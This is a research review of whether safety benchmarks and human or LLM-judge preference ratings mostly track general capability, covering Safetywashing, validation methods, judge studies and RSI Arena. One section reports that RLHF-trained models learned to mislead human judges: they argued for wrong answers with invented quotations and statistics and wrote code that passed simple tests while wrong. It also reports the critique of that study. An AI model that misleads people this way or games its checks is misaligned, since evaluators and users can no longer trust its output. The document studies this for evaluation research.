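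The audit also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among eighteen. In a quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the eighteen, the correlation was 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

The choice of score also mattered. Among the same twenty models, R-Judge's main score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, because it rewards spotting unsafe records, and more capable models are better at that. But a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, beating five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The claim that R-Judge measures capability is therefore true under one scoring method but doubtful under another.

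One correlation remained after adjusting for capability. Models that completed less of AgentHarm's harmful work also gave fewer harmful answers in a separate test with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The partial correlation across nineteen models was 0.72, with a wide interval (0.17 to 0.97) after accounting for models from the same developer. Both tests measure how readily models help with harm, so their results should still agree after controlling for capability. Some of the agreement may also arise because both tests used OpenAI models to grade answers.

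### Safety scores that rise with capability

The main precedent for testing benchmarks against a capability factor is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of AI safety mostly measure capability. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, hence the title.

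The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. Each model's capabilities score was its value on the first principal component of these scores, which accounted for 71% of the variance. The researchers reversed some safety measures so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the capabilities score. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average.

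| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to 80 conversational tasks, scored by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes from the public | 0.62 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
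| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

TruthfulQA has the problem described earlier for honesty benchmarks. Its scores would correlate with Arena votes at about 0.81 × 0.62 = 0.50 even if capability were the only link between them. A developer could report that correlation as evidence that people prefer truthful models, even if voters ignored truthfulness.

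Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of human preference largely measure capability. Their evidence is stronger for MT-Bench than for Arena, where a correlation of 0.62 leaves more than half of the variation in rankings unexplained. Even if all 26 models had Arena ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8. Zhu found a similar correlation of 0.70 with more models, which makes the estimate more credible, but both correlations are low enough that other factors could also influence votes.

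A score can be designed so that it depends less on capability, as two measures of calibration show. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of how accurate such probabilities are, correlated at 0.96 with the number of correct answers on MMLU. A measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.20. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so it works for comparing calibration methods on one model but is misleading for comparing calibration across models.

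A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability suggests that the property it measures will improve as models become more capable, even if that property is important. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that capability gains alone won't solve. A low correlation isn't enough to make a safety benchmark good, because random numbers would have one too.

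### Measuring two qualities in two ways

A developer who claims that a benchmark measures honesty needs to compare its scores with more than people's honesty ratings. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and examining all the correlations. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one quality "convergent validity" and a lack of agreement between measures of different qualities "discriminant validity".

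The table below applies their method to benchmarks and human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, using invented numbers. In the middle column, capability is the only thing linking the measures, except that the two human ratings also share a halo effect. In the last column, the honesty benchmark captures something specific to honesty.

| Correlation between | Only capability, plus a halo effect | Something specific to honesty |
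|---|---|---|
| Honesty benchmark and honesty ratings | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Honesty benchmark and helpfulness ratings | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Honesty benchmark and helpfulness benchmark | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Honesty ratings and helpfulness ratings | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The developer's headline figure is 0.72 in both columns. If the claim is true, the honesty benchmark should agree with honesty ratings more than with helpfulness ratings. That agreement should also be stronger than the agreement between the honesty and helpfulness benchmarks, and stronger than the agreement between honesty and helpfulness ratings. The figures in the middle column meet neither requirement.

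Real data often fail too. Campbell and Fiske cite a study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character. Honesty ratings correlated at 0.74 with courtesy ratings, but at only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The children were apparently recording an overall impression of each classmate.

Measurement error could explain some of this, because the word-association test was very unreliable. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) updates the method by using several measures for each combination of quality and method, which makes it possible to correct the correlations for error. A rough correction using the published reliabilities raises the correlations from 0.12 to 0.22 and from 0.74 to 0.91, so the children's honesty ratings still fail.

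What counts as a nuisance depends on the purpose, as Campbell and Fiske acknowledged. A liking for confident answers is an error if people are supposed to judge accuracy, but it is part of what the ratings should capture if the aim is to find out which assistant people enjoy using.

Kearns applies the same reasoning to capabilities. Mathematics benchmarks should agree with one another more than with tests of other skills before anyone treats mathematical reasoning as a separate ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues examined this for 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They dropped eight of the benchmarks because the scores were unreliable or too similar. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as with one another. Benchmarks of the same safety quality, such as bias, often agreed only weakly.

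BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks when the researchers scored it by accuracy. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't specify. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that the marking method affected how similarly two benchmarks ranked models even more than the quality being tested. Two benchmarks that both used an LLM judge tended to rank models alike, and after accounting for the shared marking method, testing the same quality didn't make their rankings more similar. When the researchers separated multiple-choice tests from other automatically marked tests, sharing a quality did matter, but only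 about half as much as sharing a format. If a developer validates an LLM-judged benchmark against another LLM judge's preferences, the agreement may therefore come from the judges. The researchers did not first remove the effect of general capability, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

### What a benchmark adds to a prediction

Another test is whether a benchmark improves predictions of people's preferences. Researchers first predict each model's preference rating from its general capability alone, then from its capability and benchmark score together. If the second set of predictions is more accurate for models left out of the fitting, the benchmark has incremental validity. Leaving models out is necessary because an extra input, even random numbers, always improves the fit to the data used for fitting.

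A benchmark can have incremental validity just because it improves the measurement of capability. With the loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and an estimate that correlates at 0.9 with true capability, the estimate explains 52% of the variance in preference ratings. Adding the benchmark raises this to 57%, even though only capability links the benchmark to the ratings. Someone choosing an assistant can use this gain, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark captures anything people value besides capability.

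Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a related test on four benchmarks of economically useful work, such as professional tasks and customer service. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting). Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors. For each prediction, Zhu re-estimated the factors without the configurations whose scores they would predict.

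The simple average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and it was about as large for the other eight benchmarks. However, the average did better than the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance. The two results are compatible because a set of benchmarks can contain useful information that one average misses without the economic ones forming a separate factor. The eleven benchmarks used for each prediction also included other economic ones, so the test doesn't establish that economic work needs a distinct ability. To apply the test to human preference, researchers would replace the held-out benchmark with Arena ratings, which come from outside the set of benchmarks.

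### Comparing models of similar age and size

Researchers can test whether there is one general ability or many skills that improve together by comparing models with similar parameter counts released within a few months of one another. The correlation between benchmark scores and preference ratings will fall somewhat because of range restriction, as it did earlier, from 0.72 to 0.40, when capability was the only link between them. A correlation near zero would favour separate skills, provided the models still differed on the capability estimate.

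Slopes may be easier to interpret than correlations. Suppose ratings rise by 80 points per unit of estimated capability across all models. If capability causes the ratings, the slope should also be about 80 points among models released in the same season. If the estimate merely follows a trend over time, the slope should be close to zero among models of the same age. Errors in the estimate lower the slope more when models are close together in capability. If the estimate correlates at 0.9 with true capability, the expected slope within a season is about 51 points, still far from zero.

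Developers of leading models rarely publish their models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted mainly for release date, although this also removes real progress. After the adjustment, the first factor's share of the explained variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so large that the true change could have been zero. Among 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for both compute and date lowered the share less than adjusting for date alone.

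The persuasion tests' average agreement was 0.35 among ten mostly smaller models and zero among the five leading ones, so the choice of models can matter a lot. Five models is a very small sample, but buyers and regulators care most about how the leading models rank. RSI Arena, discussed in a later section, makes a closer comparison by starting models from the same base.

### Following changes from one version to the next

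When a developer replaces a model, researchers can subtract the old version's benchmark score and preference rating from the new version's. This removes the effect of anything constant about the developer, such as a large budget or a characteristic tone. They can then correlate the changes in score with the changes in rating across many pairs of old and new versions.

Nearly every new version improves on both measures, so researchers should subtract the average gain for the period on each measure, then test whether versions with unusually large benchmark gains also have unusually large gains in preference ratings. They also need to rate the old and new versions in one calculation with the same rivals, because a preference rating has no fixed zero.

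If capability drives both measures, the remaining changes in benchmark scores and preference ratings should correlate. A new version that gives the same answers in a friendlier tone should gain votes only if something other than capability also affects preference. Under all three views, a model shouldn't gain votes because leaked questions raised its benchmark score, so the comparison should exclude known cases of leakage.

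The main difficulty is noise. If 90% of the variance in each version's rating is real, and the old and new ratings correlate at 0.8, only half the variance in the changes is real:

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

Noise lowers the correlation between changes even when the underlying link is strong. Researchers would need many votes for each version, and many pairs, to treat a weak correlation as evidence against a common cause.

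### Training only skill or only style

An experiment can answer the question more directly. Researchers would train copies of one model to improve a skill, change its style, or do both, and train other copies on neutral material for comparison. The skill training might use mathematics problems whose solutions match the original model's usual length, layout and tone. The style training would use the model's own answers, rewritten to be longer or friendlier without changing their claims. Several copies should receive each kind of training, because even identical training can produce slightly different models.

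Before collecting votes, the researchers would check that skill training had not changed style and that style training had not changed accuracy. In the earlier experiments with ChatGPT's answers and Arena data, training could have changed both. Voters would then compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers would run the usual benchmarks on every copy.

The requests should include some that need the trained skill and some that don't. If training a model in mathematics also won it more votes for travel advice, that would support a general ability or skills that improve one another. Gains only on mathematics requests would support separate skills. If training a model in style won it more votes without changing its exam scores, that would establish that preference has some causes that don't affect exam scores, and the number of votes gained would indicate how strong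 those causes are.

If training a model on a skill won it no extra votes, voters might not care about the skill, or they might not have noticed the improvement. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could tell a random half of the voters which answers were correct.

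## Whether judges prefer correct answers

The most obvious way general capability could drive preference ratings is that more capable models give more correct answers and judges notice. Judges may not notice, though, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers often missed factual errors, especially in confident answers.

### Ranking models without the answer key

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer correct answers. They took five benchmarks with answer keys, hid the keys from the judge, and checked whether the judge's preferences still ranked the models by accuracy.

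The researchers first turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options, because an answer that is only a letter has no style for a judge to react to. Between 10 and 27 models answered the questions in each benchmark. The researchers then showed a judge model two answers to the same question, warned it that either might be wrong, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident was correct. They converted these choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI.

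The last column below gives the share of model pairs that the ratings and the accuracy scores rank in opposite orders. For a random ranking, this share would be about half.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparisons | Misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 9% |
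| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 20% |

On the first four benchmarks, the rank correlation between ratings and accuracy was above 0.9. The researchers had made the task somewhat easier by dropping models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. But when they put those models back for GSM8K, which increased the total from 27 to 41 models, the share of misordered pairs rose only to about 9%.

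SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of them correctly, about as few as the weakest model it was judging. Its comparisons still put 80% of the model pairs in the right order. When it marked each answer as right or wrong instead, it misordered 38% of pairs. The researchers repeated both procedures with four other judges:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Misordered when comparing answers | Misordered when marking answers |
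|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Comparing answers worked better than marking them for three of the four weak judges, though only slightly for gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft's phi-4 marked so badly partly because it counted most admissions of ignorance as wrong answers, which pushed cautious models down the ranking. The comparisons left out such answers, so the two methods weren't tested on quite equal terms. Google's gemma-3-27b-it marked 91% of attempted answers as correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models, so it ranked the models well despite being a poor marker. With judges this weak, the result depends a good deal on which judge researchers pick.

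### Why a weak judge can rank models well

It seems paradoxical that a judge who knows almost none of the answers can rank models by accuracy. Some arithmetic makes it less mysterious. Suppose model A is correct on a share a of the questions and model B on a share b. When exactly one of their answers is correct, the judge picks it with probability c. When both are right or both are wrong, the judge tosses a coin. Then

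P(A beats B) = 0.5 + (a − b) × (c − 0.5)

A gains on questions that only A gets right and loses on questions that only B gets right, and the difference between those two shares is always a − b. So any judge with c above 0.5 will favour the more accurate model, given enough comparisons. A judge can do this without knowing the answer, as long as it finds the correct one slightly more plausible.

However, the advantage is small. If A is correct on 50% of questions and B on 40%, a good judge with c = 0.9 prefers A in 54% of comparisons, and a poor one with c = 0.6 prefers A in 51%.

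So style could reverse the order. In Remeli and Hardt's data, both answers were right or both were wrong in about 58% of comparisons. Suppose that in those cases the judge picks B's better-presented answer 57% of the time instead of choosing at random. A then loses about 4 percentage points (0.58 × 0.07), which cancels the advantage that the good judge gave it. If A's lead in accuracy were 40 points instead of 10, A would be ahead by 16 points and would still win comfortably.

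The models in the experiment differed widely in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the three least accurate scored between 4% and 11%, and the three most accurate between 45% and 54%. Remeli and Hardt corrected the ratings for the same four features as Arena's style control, and for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The correction changed the rankings little, which is not very surprising given the gaps in accuracy. On some benchmarks, the corrected ratings agreed slightly better with accuracy. The judge may well have had stylistic preferences, but they were too weak to reorder models so far apart.

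### Repetition as a sign of a weaker model

Remeli and Hardt recalculated the ratings using only comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong. If the judge chose at random in these cases, the comparisons would contain no information about accuracy. Remeli and Hardt expected little from these ratings, but they misordered only 16% of model pairs on average, compared with 10% for ratings based on all the comparisons. The more accurate model still tended to win, even though its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

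Part of the explanation is a fault the researchers call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer. It repeats the last sentence over and over, or invents a new question in the same format and answers it. A language model that checked the answers to BIG-Bench Hard found echo in 65% of them, from none of GPT-4o's to 98% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In nearly half of the pairs where both answers were right or both wrong, exactly one answer had echo. Answers with echo were less likely to be correct and less likely to win.

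This correlation could arise even if repetition had no effect on the judge's choices, so the researchers ran an experiment. They took 500 pairs of answers to BIG-Bench Hard questions in which neither answer contained repetition, and had o3 choose between them. Then they added repetition to one answer in each pair by appending the question and answer three more times. Originally o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the first answer had the repetition and rose to 81% when the second did. Since nothing else had changed, the repetition caused the difference.

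When exactly one of the two answers was correct, repetition changed the choice by only about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. The interval is wide because there were only 108 such pairs, but even its upper end of 21 points is far below the 52-point effect across the 500 pairs. The judge seems to have relied on tidiness only when it couldn't choose by correctness.

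The experiment complicates the debate about style. Repeating oneself is a matter of presentation, and a judge who penalises it when both answers are correct is not rewarding accuracy. But weaker models do it more, so the penalty moves the ratings towards the accuracy ranking:

general capability → answer stops cleanly → preference rating

Adding repetition to the formula for style control would remove part of the effect of capability, and researchers might then conclude that capability matters less to judges than it does. Adjusting for length and formatting carries the same risk, as LMSYS acknowledged. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tests whether this adjustment brings the ratings closer to an independent measure of capability, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. The adjustment brought them slightly closer in Remeli and Hardt's data, so length and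 formatting were mostly a minor source of error there.

Echo probably matters little on Arena. It is common in very small models and in models without instruction tuning, some of which were on Remeli and Hardt's initial list, but visitors to Arena mostly compare polished chat models that stop when they have finished answering. The differences between those models' answers may be a much poorer guide to capability than echo is.

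### From LLM judges to people

The conditions of this experiment favored correct answers. Every question had a known answer, the judge had instructions to choose the answer more likely to be correct, and no developer had tuned a model to win the comparisons. Arena's voters receive no such instructions, and many of their requests have no single correct answer. Remeli and Hardt limit their claim to questions with a known answer.

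People who vote on answers to their own problems seem to give correctness less weight than LLM judges do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 users who submitted a data set and compared two complete analyses of it. Three LLM judges then voted on 500 of the same pairs. Each judge agreed with the users about two thirds of the time, and the judges' rankings of the 12 models had rank correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking.

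In 37 of the pairs, the LLM judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (41%), while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This comparison favours the judges, because their own opinions defined which report was more correct. With only 37 pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%, so they may have been indifferent to correctness or slightly preferred it. Correctness is unlikely to have decided most of the users' votes.

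Users cited accuracy in 49% of the votes with a stated reason, second only to completeness at 61%. But the reports averaged 13 pages, and checking the statistics in two of them takes far longer than looking at the charts.

People do better when they can see the evidence. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared answers alongside the source material the answers should have drawn on. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. An LLM judge assigned the scores, so this too is agreement with a model's opinion of correctness. If people do pick the correct answer about 70% of the time when only one is correct, the formula above implies that their votes will rank models with very different accuracy in the right order. Under the same assumption,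 a fairly mild preference for one model's style could reverse the order of two models with similar accuracy.

### When people can't check the answer

Training on preferences could widen the gap between what is correct and what looks correct. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot is adjusted to score higher. If those people can't spot errors, the chatbot may learn to make errors that are harder to notice instead of making fewer of them.

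In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models with three kinds of reward, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers, with bonuses for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

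| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Judges' approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tried, even when it was wrong. Judges spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

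However, the reading experiment had serious faults. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the story. Since the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

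Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then repeated the training with the general reward model, the kind trained on people's preferences. They gave the reward model and the chatbot the full story, used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to what guessing would achieve. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. Cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, but the researchers doubted that the cuts explained most of the effect in that experiment.

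The original researchers defended the design in a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique. They argued that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitated the situation of real people, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article.

The reply reasonably describes some voters, but it narrows what the experiment establishes. Training for approval makes errors more convincing when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to get the answer right. When both have it, the same kind of training can make a model more accurate, which supports the idea that correctness leads to preference. The human judgements also came from a very difficult task. Even before training, readers misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with about half if they had guessed.

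A more recent study without these faults found a milder version of the problem. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps a rater tell whether its answer is correct. They tested two small models at successive stages of training, using language models as raters. For one of the models, Tulu 3.1 8B, training on preferences made errors in school mathematics harder to catch. Before this training, raters who read the model's explanations rejected 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without them. After it, they rejected only 60%.

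Across seven models and five benchmarks, the most accurate models also tended to give the most misleading explanations when they were wrong. This would strengthen the link between capability and votes by leading raters to accept more of the better models' errors. For example, if raters accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, they approve 70% of answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and 80% from one that is right 80% of the time. If they instead accept 60% of the second model's errors because those errors are more convincing, its approval rises to 84%. Its lead grows from 10 points to 14, and the extra 4 points come entirely from wrong answers.

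A small human study in the same work suggests that explanations don't help voters recognize correct answers. Nineteen students who had passed a mathematics test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's reasoning. That difference is too small to show that explanations do harm. These students also had the skill to check the answers themselves, and most evidently did.

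### Expert and lay judges

If voters fail to prefer correct answers mainly because they can't check them, experts' rankings of models should differ from lay people's and match the models' accuracy more closely. Few data sets allow a direct comparison, because they seldom contain separate ratings of the same answers from both groups.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a dataset in which three experts and five crowd workers had each rated 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the article. The two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on the article, and unlike the experts' ratings, they differed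 between the 16 systems no more than chance would produce. Hiring more crowd workers would therefore have made their average more precise, but it still couldn't have ranked the systems.

An LLM judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts, from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but no more with the crowd. Remeli and Hardt's result may therefore not apply to the public, because an LLM judge can reflect what experts value while ordinary raters respond to something else.

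The data set is probably an extreme case. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, whereas the crowd workers rated once and alone. Both groups also scored the summaries out of five, and asking them to choose between two summaries might have revealed differences that the crowd's scores didn't show. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right.

Other comparisons find partial agreement. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from models with web search and agreed with the original users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers found strong signs of one kind of empathy in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. The experts may have been harder to impress or may have applied a stricter definition. *Faithful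 or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten lay people and five physicians rate medical answers and found no consistent pattern. Lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, but found ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand.

LLM judges don't match the best experts either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examined long answers to research questions and found that an LLM judge agreed more with people who knew the general area than with specialists in the exact topic. A benchmark that uses such a judge may therefore reward answers that would satisfy a well-informed non-specialist.

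Experts consider more than accuracy when they vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who compared answers to their own medical questions. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of these votes, citing depth and detail in about a third and accuracy in about a fifth. GPT-4o ranked above o1, which OpenAI had designed for harder reasoning. Style had only a modest influence, as the ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96.

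The clinicians' reasons don't prove that they care more about detail than accuracy. If both answers are medically sound, accuracy can't decide the vote, which leaves detail to decide it. That would resemble the comparisons in which Remeli and Hardt's judge chose between two correct answers. But clinicians also ask questions they don't know the answer to, and then their training is only of limited help in judging which response is correct.

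In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). Arena's voters usually know less about the subject and have no patient to worry about, so on questions this hard their votes probably depend even less on which answer is correct.

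## What happens when models start from the same base

Models from different developers differ in size, training data and budget, and any of these could raise both benchmark scores and votes. Models built on the same base share their size and pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They differ only in post-training, the shorter stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If benchmark scores and votes still rise together among these models, differences in size and pretraining can't be the reason.

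In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to this comparison. In September and October 2026, they had ten AI agents each post-train a copy of one base model, then collected benchmark scores and human votes for the resulting models. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and trained it further, so changes in the two measures can also be compared.

### Ten assistants from one base model

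Each agent trained a copy of the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters. The agents ran on models from ten companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each could use 1,000 hours of GPU time over six days and chose its own data and training methods. Their instructions named no benchmark and banned training on test questions. A later search of their files found that none had trained on a benchmark's test set. Here, "the DeepSeek-trained model" means the copy that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained, not one of DeepSeek's own products.

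The researchers scored every model on 20 benchmarks. To put the scores on one scale, they compared them with those of the base model and of NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself made from the same base:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base model's score)

On GPQA Diamond, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA Instruct 66.0% and the Astra-trained model 46.0%, which closed 61% of the gap between the base and NVIDIA Instruct. The researchers used only the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base by more than 10 points, since dividing by a tiny gap would exaggerate trivial differences. Overall progress, the median of a model's 12 results, ranged from 32% for the Step-trained model to 76% for the Astra-trained one.

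The votes came from a website modelled on Chatbot Arena. Some voters were attending COLM, a conference on language models, so they may have been more expert than Arena's usual visitors. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they discarded all votes from any browser whose votes mostly failed this check. They also slipped in some comparisons with an off-topic answer, which voters rejected in 100 of 102 cases. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed. The ratings use only 795 of these because the researchers excluded conversations in which the models could search the web.

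### Progress and popularity across the ten models

Benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, or 0.72 with style control. That is close to the 0.70 Zhu found between capability and Arena rank among 69 models from many developers. The similarity suggests that the usual agreement doesn't depend on differences in size or pretraining. But with ten models, a conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.94.

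Individual benchmarks varied far more:

| Benchmark | What models have to do | Correlation with ratings (no style control) |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Answer real users' requests, marked by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Answer difficult requests, marked by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 0.77 |
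| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Solve competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, chance could easily produce a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65, so the two mathematics results could reflect no relation or a moderate one in either direction.

The overall correlation of 0.73 also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Recalculating progress from the published scores with one benchmark left out at a time gives correlations from about 0.3 (without GPQA Diamond) to more than 0.85 (without MRCR, a test of finding details in long conversations). Progress is the median of 12 very uneven results, so removing one can change it a lot. Without GPQA Diamond, for example, the Muse-trained model's progress rises from 45% to 56%, which puts a model that voters disliked in second place.

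GPQA Diamond matters so much because the three models with the lowest scores on it were also the three that voters rated lowest. Two of them scored low mainly because they often left out the final line beginning with "Answer:" that the test requires, not because they knew too little science. The Step-trained model left it out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far worse than guessing. The Muse-trained model left it out of 1,335, often because it was still reasoning when it ran out of space. Both models also did worse in the votes because of answers that were very short or that the website had to force after unfinished reasoning. Part of the agreement between this exam and the votes may therefore come from whether a model had learned to finish an answer properly. The base model never stopped writing on its own, so every agent had to teach its model to stop.

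The Muse-trained model also accounts for the AIME result. It solved 67% of the problems, compared with 22% for NVIDIA Instruct with its reasoning mode switched off, but ranked eighth of ten in voters' ratings after style control. Its agent had trained it on long worked solutions, which help with competition problems but do little for someone who wants a clear reply. Without this model, the correlation between AIME and the unadjusted ratings would be about 0.45. The test has only 30 problems, and three of the models solved none.

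WildBench agrees with the votes so closely that capability may not be the only reason. The partial correlation between WildBench and the unadjusted ratings is about 0.8, controlling for progress recalculated from the other eleven benchmarks. It falls to about 0.65 with style-controlled ratings, so WildBench's judge and the voters probably share some preference for length and formatting. The remaining correlation could reflect conversational skill that the other benchmarks hardly measure, or it could be spurious, because progress is such an unreliable measure of capability.

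### A second round of training on the votes

Each agent then received the questions, both answers and the votes from between 213 and 276 comparisons involving its own model, and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers opened a second voting website for the new versions and kept the unchanged NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference. They measured each model's gain as the change in its style-controlled rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct's.

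| Agent | Gap to NVIDIA Instruct (rating points) | Change in benchmark progress (percentage points) | Median answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −207 → −35 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | −160 → −62 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −92 → −24 | −18 | 342 → 460 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | −156 → −96 | +3 | 269 → 375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −113 → −68 | +3 | 358 → 382 |
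| Grok 4.7 | −56 → −46 | −1 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | −70 → −61 | −2 | 523 → 414 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +1 → +7 | +11 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | −112 → −125 | 0 | 394 → 468 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −69 → −83 | +4 | 335 → 322 |

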